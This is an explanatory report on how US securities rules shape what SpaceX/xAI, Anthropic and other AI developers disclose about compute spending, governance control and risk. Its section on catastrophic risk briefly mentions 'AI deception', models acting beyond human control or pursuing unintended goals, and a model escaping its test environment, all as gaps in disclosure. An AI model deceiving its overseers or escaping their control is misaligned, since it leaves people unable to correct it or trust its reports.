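# What stock-market rules make frontier AI companies disclose about computing costs, control and risk

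## What a listed company must disclose, and which AI developers are listed

In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must publish a detailed account of its business, finances, management and risks, and keep it up to date for as long as the shares trade. Congress set up this system through the Securities Act of 1933, which governs first sales of shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs later trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the detailed rules and enforces them. Its task is to see that investors have the information to judge a share for themselves. It does not decide whether a company is a good investment or whether its products are safe.

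These rules now apply to several frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. SpaceX, which acquired the developer xAI in February 2026, sold shares to the public that June, and Anthropic followed in November. Both need very large sums for compute, the computing capacity (chiefly chips in data centers) used to build models, known as training, and to run them to answer users, known as inference. A private company can largely keep to itself what it pays for compute, the terms on which its owners control it and its own view of its risks, but a listed company has to write about all three, although the rules leave it considerable discretion.

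### The filings

A US company going public files a registration statement on Form S-1, which consists mainly of the prospectus, the document buyers are meant to rely on. The company may first send the SEC a confidential draft, which it revises in response to written comments from SEC staff. It must make the filing public at least fifteen days before starting its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors. The SEC releases its comments and the company's answers no sooner than twenty business days after it clears the registration. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, but did not give a price or number of shares.

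SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is an unfinished prospectus. Its cover, dated June 1, 2026, has blanks for the price, the number of shares and Elon Musk's percentage of the votes. It also carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any state regulator has judged the document's accuracy. SEC staff can press a company for a fuller explanation, but they do not inspect its data centers or test its models.

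After listing, the company files an annual report, Form 10-K, which contains audited accounts and covers most of the same topics as the prospectus. After each of the first three quarters, it files a shorter report, Form 10-Q. This contains unaudited accounts and, as FindLaw's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* explains, enough discussion for a reader to assess what has changed since the last year-end. Anthropic listed so late in 2026 that its first periodic report will be a 10-K in early 2027.

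Companies must report certain events on Form 8-K within four business days, rather than wait for the next quarterly report. These events include a major acquisition, the departure of a director or top executive, a change of auditor, and a cybersecurity incident that the company judges to be material. The SEC's list does not include a model escaping its test environment or turning out to have a dangerous capability. A company may choose to report such an event on an 8-K, but it has to disclose the event only if another rule requires it.

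Companies must also file their most important contracts as exhibits, including any on which the business substantially depends. A developer's agreement with its main cloud provider may well qualify. But the company can black out terms it considers both immaterial and confidential, so the public version of a compute contract can lack the figures outsiders most want.

### What Regulation S-K requires

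The SEC sets out the topics for the written parts of these filings in the numbered items of Regulation S-K. The list in the University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Regulation S-K* begins with the description of the business (Item 101), property (102) and legal proceedings (103). Mine safety (104) and cybersecurity (106) have their own items, but AI safety does not, so a developer must put anything it tells investors about AI safety under the general items.

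Item 101 gives companies wide latitude in what they write, and much of it reads like a sales pitch. But their disclosures can include physical details that private developers seldom volunteer. For example, SpaceX wrote that its two COLOSSUS data centers together provide about one gigawatt of compute power.

The warnings come under Item 105. A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky", in the wording that the National Law Review reproduces. Until 2020 the rule referred to the "most significant" factors. The SEC changed the word to "material" in the hope of getting fewer generic warnings and shorter lists. The risk factors must follow directly after the prospectus summary and must be in plain English, as FindLaw's *Risk factors* sets out, and a discussion longer than fifteen pages needs a summary of no more than two. Nothing in Item 105 obliges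 a company to estimate how likely a risk is, or to describe the safeguards against it. Lawyers also have good reason to include every danger they can think of, because a clear warning helps the company if shareholders later sue. The presence of a risk factor is therefore weak evidence that management thinks the event likely. (A warning can itself mislead when the event has already happened, a point on which the courts have ruled several times.)

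Item 303, management's discussion and analysis, is the most useful part for anyone interested in computing costs. Here the company explains its results in words and looks ahead. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, the section on cash should give a clear picture of the company's ability to generate it and to meet known or reasonably likely future needs. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize and Enhance Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2020), described two requirements that bear directly on AI developers:

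- The company must disclose its material cash requirements, including commitments for capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers), what the money is for and where it will come from.
- It must disclose known events that are reasonably likely to change the relationship between its costs and its revenues in a material way. A signed cloud contract that will push up costs faster than sales would be an example.

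The same amendments also removed the requirement that companies publish a table of their contractual obligations, including purchase contracts, sorted by the years in which payments were due. The SEC reasoned that most of the information was available elsewhere in the filing. Each company now chooses its own format, so comparing two developers' commitments takes more work than it would have with the table.

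Other items concern the people in charge. Item 407, published in the government's online eCFR as *Corporate governance*, requires a company to identify each director who is independent of management and to describe the board's main committees. In the proxy statement that shareholders receive before they elect directors, the company must also describe the board's role in overseeing risk. A developer could use that description to explain who reviews a decision to release a powerful model, but Item 407 does not require that much detail.

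Item 404 requires a company to describe transactions with its insiders when the insider has a material interest, but does not forbid them. Carpenter Wellington's *What Public Companies Should Know About Related Party Transactions Disclosure* gives the threshold as $120,000. The insiders, called "related persons", include directors, executive officers and shareholders with a stake of about 5% or more. This matters for AI developers because they often buy compute from their own investors or share projects with a founder's other companies. SpaceX, for instance, is planning a chip factory called Terafab with Tesla, which Musk also runs.

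Two legal forms affect how much power ordinary shareholders have. The first is the controlled company, in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors and independent oversight of pay and nominations. A controlled company may claim an exemption from these rules, but its audit committee must still be independent. SpaceX told investors that it would be a controlled company and would use the exemptions. The public buys Class A shares with one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Days before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, wrote to SpaceX about the arrangement, citing its long-held principle of one share, one vote. The SEC accepts the arrangement so long as the prospectus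 describes it.

The second is the public benefit corporation, a form both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken. Directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders' interests, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance these against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) listed this duty among the things investors had to account for when valuing Anthropic. OpenAI adopted the form in 2025 and technically remains under a nonprofit's control, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires a statement to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has pursued its purpose, but does not require an outside audit of that statement. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance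 these interests, so a person harmed by a model has no standing to sue on that ground.

### Materiality and liability

Most of these duties apply only to "material" information, a term defined by two Supreme Court decisions. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), shareholders in a merger complained that they had not learned enough about how far the buyer already controlled their company. The Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder *might* find important, because it feared that companies would bury investors in trivial detail.

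That standard is hard to apply to events that may never happen, which the Court addressed in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price the buyer eventually paid. The Court held that materiality depends on weighing the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company, and rejected a rule that merger talks become material only when the two sides reach agreement.

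Suppose a frontier developer worth $500 billion faces a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy it. Weighing the accident's probability against its size gives an expected loss of $5 billion, which few investors would call trivial, even though the accident will probably never happen. But there is no agreed figure for the probability, and the law does not require a company to calculate the expected loss or publish it, so two companies with identical risks could reach different conclusions in good faith.

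Both tests are also limited to what matters to investors. A harm to outsiders counts if it would lead to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers on a scale that matters to the share price. If it would not affect the company's prospects, it may be legally immaterial, however severe it is for the people harmed.

A company does not have to disclose a fact merely because it is material. "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading," the Supreme Court wrote in *Basic*. For years it was unclear whether the items of Regulation S-K create a duty that private investors can enforce. Bloomberg Law's *When Rules Collide* (2017) described a case that was expected to resolve the question for Item 303, but the parties settled before the Court could rule. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud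 rule, but can sue when an omission turns something the company did say into a half-truth. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out what Item 303 requires.

The law imposes its strictest liability for errors in the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the 1933 Act, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, every director, the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and experts such as the auditors, who are liable for the parts they certified. The company has almost no defense once the buyers prove the error. The others can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which is why banks and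 their lawyers spend months checking a prospectus.

Damages under Section 11 are broadly the fall in a share's value from the price the buyer paid, with that price capped at the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If the price fell to $60 because of an error in the prospectus, buyers in the offering could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total for the 980 million shares sold. The company could reduce the sum by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

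Lawsuits over statements made after the offering usually rest on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the 1934 Act. It covers false or misleading statements in connection with any purchase or sale of securities, whether in a 10-K, an interview or a post on social media. Private plaintiffs must prove more than they would under Section 11. They must show that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless (a state of mind called scienter), and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The rule also protects people who buy shares in unlisted companies, so OpenAI is already subject to it when it raises money privately.

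In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements by companies that already report to the SEC. If a company labels a forecast as such and adds meaningful warnings, shareholders generally cannot win damages when the forecast fails. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. A newly listed company has no history of public reports against which investors can check its forecasts, and its owners stand to receive a lot of money if investors believe them. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, states a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of compute into space each year. The statutory safe harbor does not cover that statement, but it could cover the same words in a later annual report. SpaceX can still point to the warnings around its forecasts under a narrower defense that courts developed before the 1995 law.

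### Where compute appears in the accounts

Companies have no line called "compute" in their accounts and instead report the cost in several places, depending on what the chips do and who owns them.

Inference for customers usually belongs in cost of revenue, the direct expense of delivering what the company sells. Training usually belongs in research and development. US accounting rules generally make companies deduct research spending from profit immediately, even if the resulting model earns money for years. A developer that spends $1 billion on training in one year and sells access to the model in the next will therefore look less profitable in the first year, and more profitable in the second, than if the spending were matched to the revenue it produced.

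SpaceX follows this pattern in its AI segment. It lists data center leases, energy, server depreciation and public cloud hosting under cost of revenue, without using the word inference. Its research expenses relate mainly to training its model Grok and include cloud computing, power generation and depreciation of processors, so the same kinds of cost appear on both lines. The same chips can train a model one week and serve users the next, and management has to decide how to divide their cost. No accounting rule prescribes a method, so different developers' gross margins (revenue minus cost of revenue, as a share of revenue) may not be comparable.

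When a company buys its own chips and buildings, it records the payment as capital expenditure and spreads the cost over the assets' expected life as depreciation, so profit does not fall by the full amount at once. Servers that cost $10 billion add $2 billion a year to expenses if management expects them to last five years, or $2.5 billion if it expects four. During rapid building, a company spends cash much faster than it records the expense. In 2025, SpaceX's AI segment had capital expenditure of $12.7 billion and depreciation and amortization of $3.6 billion.

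Whether a developer owns or rents its data centers also affects its adjusted profit figures. SpaceX highlights "Segment Adjusted EBITDA", which excludes depreciation and therefore most of the cost of chips it has already bought. Rent paid to a cloud provider would normally still be deducted, so a developer that owns its data centers can look more profitable than one that rents the same capacity.

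Future cloud contracts are the easiest computing costs to miss. A developer that signs a five-year agreement for $50 billion of capacity starting next year has no expense yet and, in most cases, no debt on its balance sheet. The purchase commitment appears in the notes to the accounts, where the company lists fixed obligations that it cannot cancel. If the contract gives the developer control over specific equipment, accountants treat it as a lease, and a liability goes on the balance sheet once the equipment is available for use. A company may report no figure for arrangements without binding orders. SpaceX told investors that its contracts for parts and raw materials generally lack long-term binding orders, and that the size of future purchases is hard to project.

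A new US accounting standard will require listed companies to show how much depreciation and employee pay is included in each main expense line, starting with annual reports for 2027. Readers will then be able to see how much of a company's research spending is hardware depreciation, but still not how much compute went into training.

### Who is listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares, and the price closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). It was the largest initial offering on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), so many readers of its prospectus are not professional analysts.

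OpenAI has taken only the first step, a confidential S-1, which it announced on June 8, 2026 because it expected the news to leak. It added that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the delay. Its president, Greg Brockman, repeated in November that the company expects to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until OpenAI files publicly, investors and the public have no right to see the draft.

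Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have filed annual and quarterly reports for years, but their accounts cover AI development alongside many other activities. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax issued prospectuses and listed in Hong Kong. They must now publish annual and half-yearly reports under the exchange's rules, and they do not file SEC forms.

| Company | Status in early December 2026 | Raised in the initial offering |
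|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed on Nasdaq, June 2026 | $75 billion |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq, November 19, 2026 | $81.3 billion, at $83 a share |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential S-1 announced June 8, 2026; listing planned for 2027 | None yet |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | Listed on Nasdaq since 1986, 1997, 2004 and 2012 | Offerings long predate current AI spending |
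| Zhipu | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | About $560 million |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | About $620 million |

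## SpaceX and xAI: an AI developer inside a rocket company

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build the Grok family of models. As a private company, it did not have to publish accounts. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined business. The prospectus SpaceX published a few months later was the first in the United States to disclose the finances of a large AI developer that had until recently been an independent company.

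Because Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, investors got more financial history than they usually would after an acquisition. A buyer normally includes an acquired business in its results only from the date of purchase. When the same person controls both companies, US accounting rules treat them as if they had already been combined. SpaceX therefore recast its results back to 2023 to include xAI and X.

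### What the AI segment contains

A listed company with several lines of business must report results for each of them. These lines, called segments, follow the way top management receives figures and divides money, so what outsiders can see depends on how the company is organized. SpaceX's three segments are Space (rockets), Connectivity (mainly Starlink, its satellite internet service) and AI.

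| Segment | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit or loss, 2025 | Capital expenditure, 2025 | Capital expenditure, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | –$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | –$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Whole company | $18.7 billion | –$2.6 billion | $20.7 billion | $10.1 billion |

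AI brought in 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 and accounted for 61% of its capital expenditure, a share that rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026. The company's operations generated only $1.0 billion of cash that quarter, about a tenth of what it spent on long-lived assets. SpaceX raised another $7.1 billion, mostly by borrowing or selling shares, but its cash still fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion.

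The segment is a poor measure of what it costs to develop Grok. It includes X, so advertising on a social network counts as AI revenue. In 2023 the segment lost $4.0 billion even though it spent less than $0.5 billion on long-lived assets and had almost no computing capacity, so most of the loss presumably came from X. The segment also excludes some spending that serves AI. SpaceX plans to put data centers in orbit and told investors that these will make economic sense at scale only if its Starship rocket becomes fully reusable. But it reports Starship research, which cost $3.0 billion in 2025, under its Space segment.

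The physical figures are more useful. SpaceX reports "nameplate compute draw", the rated power of its computing hardware, which grew from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 1 gigawatt in March 2026. Between the start of 2023 and March 2026, the segment spent $26.5 billion on long-lived assets, or about $27 billion per gigawatt. This estimate is crude because the spending includes unfinished sites and SpaceX rounds the capacity. But outsiders can compare it with the company's claim that it built COLOSSUS II for "considerably" less per megawatt than the industry norm. SpaceX gives no number for that claim in the prospectus summary.

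### Spending and revenue since the listing

SpaceX's first two quarterly reports after the June listing quickly changed the picture of its AI segment's finances. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) gave the segment's second-quarter revenue, and Fortune (2026) gave its capital expenditure. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gave both figures for the third quarter.

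| Period | AI revenue | AI capital expenditure | Capital expenditure per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $3.20 billion | $12.73 billion | $3.98 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.82 billion | $7.72 billion | $9.44 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.56 billion | $15.8 billion | $6.17 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.56 billion | $16.44 billion | $2.18 |

In nine months the AI segment spent about $40 billion on long-lived assets, more than three times its total for 2025. Company-wide capital expenditure, which includes spending outside AI, was $18.4 billion in the second quarter. At that rate SpaceX would spend $73.5 billion in a year, Fortune calculated, whereas analysts had expected $48.7 billion. SpaceX had warned in its risk factors that capital expenditure would increase "substantially", but gave no amount. Investors who had bought on the basis of the prospectus learned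 the scale two months later, and the shares fell 11% after the results, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026).

Whether the segment made a profit in the second quarter depends on the measure used. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but earned $1.15 billion in adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation. SpaceX had said in its prospectus that it expected its AI infrastructure to take several years to produce sustained profits on that measure. The segment's adjusted EBITDA was positive in the second quarter because SpaceX had begun renting chips to other developers, and the rent counts in full toward that measure.

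In the third quarter, SpaceX as a whole made its first operating profit since listing, and its AI revenue overtook Starlink's. AI revenue was nearly three times that of the previous quarter and nine times that of a year earlier. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributed the rise to computing leases, Grok and the acquisition of Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. Because the total combines rent, an acquired business, subscriptions and advertising, it is a poor measure of demand for Grok itself. EconoTimes noted that SpaceX did not identify its AI customers' industries or disclose how much revenue came from outside the technology sector. The analyst Craig Moffett argued that SpaceX needs customers outside that sector for its building program to pay off.

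Readers comparing SpaceX's filings also have to track changes in terminology. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter calls the AI segment "Super Intelligence" and uses "SI" in place of "AI".

These unaudited quarterly numbers also warrant some caution. SpaceX told investors before the listing that it had found deficiencies in its internal controls over financial reporting, had not yet tested those controls to the standard for public companies, and could not rule out a material weakness. Its auditor does not have to report on the controls until the second annual report, due in early 2028.

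### What the prospectus revealed about Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent capacity in both COLOSSUS data centers to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. At full price the contract is worth $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's entire revenue in 2025, so SpaceX could hardly treat it as immaterial. SpaceX set out the main terms in the prospectus summary:

- Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026.
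- In return it gets the use of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of the work of training and running models, along with other processors, storage and networking.
- After the first three months, either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

These terms let anyone estimate a price that a developer would normally keep from its rivals. Anthropic pays about $3,850 per GPU per month, or $5.30 an hour. This figure is only loosely comparable with advertised rental prices, because the fee covers more than the GPUs and SpaceX's summary does not break the GPUs down by model. Even so, SpaceX's filing revealed far more than Anthropic had to disclose at the time. Anthropic's own prospectus was still a confidential draft, which it announced on the same day that SpaceX filed this amended version. A private company can therefore lose control of some of its cost information when a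 supplier goes public.

At the full monthly price, the contract would total about $44 billion from July 2026 through May 2029. But after the first three months, either side can cancel with notice, and payments over the notice period would total about $3.75 billion. SiliconANGLE reported that all the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter together carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales. The cancellation clause probably explains most of the gap between that figure and $44 billion, since accounting rules generally exclude future revenue that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty.

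The clause limits Anthropic's commitment but leaves part of the company's computing capacity under a competitor's control. SpaceX told investors that the arrangement lets it take back the capacity for its own projects. Anthropic has other suppliers, so the contract does not show its total computing commitments.

SpaceX also faces a risk from its compute customers. It warned that some may not generate cash and may depend on outside capital to pay their bills. If they lost that funding, a customer with the same notice terms as Anthropic could leave within three months, and SpaceX would still own the chips.

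SpaceX disclosed less about its customers after it was listed. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name that customer. In the second-quarter report, an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 19.5% of revenue, and The Next Web inferred that this was Anthropic. That share is about $1.5 billion, which supports the inference because it is close to the $1.6 billion at which SiliconANGLE put revenue from the new cloud agreements. If the inference is right, nearly all of SpaceX's new cloud revenue that quarter came from Anthropic, a competitor.

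### Musk's control

SpaceX reported that it had 8.25 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 5.33 billion Class B shares, with ten votes each, on October 15, 2026. Class B therefore made up 39% of the shares and carried 87% of the votes. A person who held only Class B shares could have a majority of all votes with about 23% of the company's stock.

SpaceX told investors that Musk would hold more than half of the Class B shares and more than half of all votes. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors. Musk could therefore still choose most of the board if his share of the total vote fell below half, as long as he held most of the Class B shares.

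About a fifth of all votes come from Class B shares that Musk has not yet earned. He received 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can vote now but will own outright only if SpaceX meets its targets. One billion of them depend on the company's market value and on a permanent Mars colony with at least one million inhabitants. The other 302 million depend on market value and on data centers outside Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year, about 100,000 times the capacity SpaceX had in March 2026. Both awards also require Musk to remain employed by the company.

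A company's board can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive. Under SpaceX's charter, only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so he decides himself whether he stays. If the directors believed he was about to release a dangerous AI model, they could object or resign, but they could not dismiss him.

Under the controlled-company exemptions, only the audit committee must be fully independent, and its main task is to oversee the accounts.

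Other shareholders have few ways to press for a change of policy. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder or group must own 3% of the voting shares, have held them for at least six months, and solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. A 3% stake would have cost around $43 billion in early August, when Fortune reported that the shares had fallen by about half from their peak of $211. A pension fund that wanted a vote on whether SpaceX should publish its safety tests of Grok would need a stake of that size, alone or with partners. The bylaws also restrict shareholders' lawsuits.

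SpaceX told investors that its charter allows Musk to compete with it and to take certain business opportunities elsewhere. It is working with Tesla, another Musk company, on Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do the work of a whole software company. When SpaceX filed its prospectus, the two companies had not settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property. By the third quarter, SpaceX was listing a "potential combination with Tesla" among the subjects of its forward-looking statements. Musk would be on both sides of such a deal, and SpaceX cautioned that the talks might not continue.

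### The warnings about Grok

The AI risk factors are most specific about harms that had already drawn lawsuits or attention from regulators. SpaceX said that two Grok features, the "Spicy" mode for generating images and video and the "Unhinged" voice mode, carry heightened risks, including explicit content, nonconsensual or exploitative imagery, misinformation and harassment. The company presented the modes as giving users more flexibility and control. It said that new laws might force it to change or withdraw them, but did not commit to doing so.

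SpaceX then disclosed that US and foreign authorities were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualized content depicting children. Plaintiffs had filed proposed class actions over the same allegations. SpaceX added that it had already lost access to some markets because of regulatory action, though it did not name them in that passage. Ireland's data protection regulator had opened a large inquiry in February 2026 into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's. The US Federal Trade Commission was asking several companies how they had tested the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

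A private xAI could have avoided making most of these disclosures in one place, but they give readers little help in judging the size of the problem. SpaceX did not say in the risk factors how many harmful images Grok had produced, what safeguards it had added or how well they worked. It also did not estimate there what the cases might cost, and referred readers to its sections on legal proceedings and contingencies. It opened the risk factors with a notice that past events appear only as examples, and that including them does not indicate whether other risks have already occurred.

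SpaceX estimated its total potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. But it wrote in its risk factors that the commercial value of frontier models "remains largely unproven", and that it was uncertain how long models would keep improving as developers add compute and data. SpaceX's computing capacity also depends heavily on gas turbines. Opponents had sued, or threatened to sue, alleging that the company ran turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the required permits. SpaceX said that it had since obtained the permits, but that a court order could still cut off power its data centers need.

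### What is missing on catastrophic risk and oversight

Neither the prospectus summary nor the risk factors discuss the dangers safety researchers regard as most severe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting beyond human control. SpaceX does mention "AI deception" in a long list of risks, next to bias and sycophancy, and it says that outsiders have used AI for cyberattacks. It also warns that governments might restrict AI if people come to see it as too disruptive to society, and it presents that restriction as the danger to investors.

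The summary mentions existential threats to humanity, but as a reason to settle other planets. In the same pages, SpaceX describes AI as functioning "with growing autonomy" and promotes Macrohard as a way to build companies run by AI. It does not discuss what might go wrong if such a system pursued a goal its operators had not intended.

SpaceX addresses safety testing in a single clause. It says that it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI, and that it may still fail to find every problem. SpaceX does not say in the risk factors which tests Grok must pass before release, who runs them, or whether a failed test would delay the release. It mentions California's frontier AI law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act only as examples of rules that could raise costs or delay new systems.

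SpaceX describes the risks of its rockets much more concretely in the same document. It explains that its launches need licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, led to formal mishap investigations, and that Starship can fly again only after the FAA finds that the problem does not affect public safety. It also says that an accident could kill people. Rockets have exploded in public view, and a regulator can ground them, so the danger is hard to leave out and its effect on revenue is easy to explain. No federal agency had equivalent power to stop the release of Grok, so a serious flaw in the model would not automatically produce an event that SpaceX had to disclose to investors. Given these differences, the more concrete discussion of rockets does not prove that SpaceX takes AI safety less seriously.

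The summary and risk factors also name no director, committee or executive responsible for AI safety. SpaceX does not have to describe the board's role in overseeing risk until it issues the proxy statement for its next election of directors, and it can do so without mentioning Grok.

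## What Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax told investors about computing costs

Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay to use its Claude models, so its accounts show a frontier developer's finances more clearly than those of SpaceX's AI segment, which includes a social network. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contained results up to June 30 but left the total for the company's computing commitments blank. An amendment on November 2 added that total and the third-quarter results, and another on November 10 raised the total slightly. Press reports from late October and mid-November can therefore give different numbers for the same item.

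### Compute costs against revenue

Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The table below combines those ratios with later figures from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, and the $8.945 billion total cost for the first half of 2026 from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The cost for the first quarter of 2026 is that total minus the second-quarter cost.

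| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| 2025, full year | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.59 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

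Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic attributed the improvement up to June to revenue growing faster than the cost of the capacity it had committed to in advance. A developer with fixed computing costs earns more on each extra sale, but its costs stay the same if sales fall.

Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% in the third quarter while its revenue rose 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes two reasons from the amended prospectus: a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations, and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

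Short-term capacity thus made up about half of the quarter's computing bill. Anthropic does not say how much more it paid for this capacity than it would have under long-term contracts. If the premium was 50%, the company paid about $1.7 billion extra, enough to account for the whole operating loss. Anthropic estimates that price cuts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Signing too few long-term contracts is therefore also expensive, which helps to explain why Anthropic has signed so many.

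### Research and serving customers

Anthropic estimated for investors how its compute is split between research and serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third of the first-half compute bill went on serving Claude's customers. At least $6 billion in six months therefore went mostly to research and development.

The cost of revenue supports the same conclusion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put it at $2.4 billion in the first half, or 27% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense. Kahn also gave $9.7 billion as the compute and infrastructure cost of research alone, which cannot be right because it exceeds that total. The $9.7 billion may be the full research budget, including salaries.

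On these numbers, Anthropic had a gross margin of about 85% in the first half, even though its total compute costs were 55% of revenue. Judging by that margin, each sale appears very profitable. But the total includes the cost of developing the next model, without which customers would probably leave for a competitor. An investor who treats research as optional will value the company much more highly than one who treats it as a running cost.

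The gross margin also depends on how management allocates the cost of chips used for both research and serving customers. Moving $1 billion of computing cost from research to cost of revenue would have cut the first-half gross margin by about six percentage points without changing total spending. Research compute is a broader category than training and can include small experiments, abandoned models, the production of training data, and testing.

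### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue, but its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the loss to the rise in the company's own value.

Anthropic had raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed terms. It records these notes at their current value and counts any increase as a loss. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for ten million shares worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $250, the company owes the investor shares worth $2.5 billion and reports a loss of $1.5 billion, though no cash leaves the company. The other shareholders do bear a real cost, because the lender gets shares for less than they are now worth,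 but that cost comes from the terms of an old loan and is unrelated to whether Claude makes money.

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, so the notes became much more valuable. The first-half loss breaks down roughly as follows:

- $72.4 billion from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments
- $8.8 billion from revaluing agreements under which investors would buy such notes
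- $0.7 billion from operations
- about $1.1 billion in the other direction from remaining items, probably interest on the company's cash for the most part.

Attempts to remove the accounting effect can give quite different results. Parekh cited a calculation by The Information, a technology news site, that removed only the $72.4 billion and found an underlying loss of about $8.4 billion, which would be larger than Anthropic's loss for all of 2025. But the $8.8 billion is also a revaluation, and with both removed the company roughly broke even.

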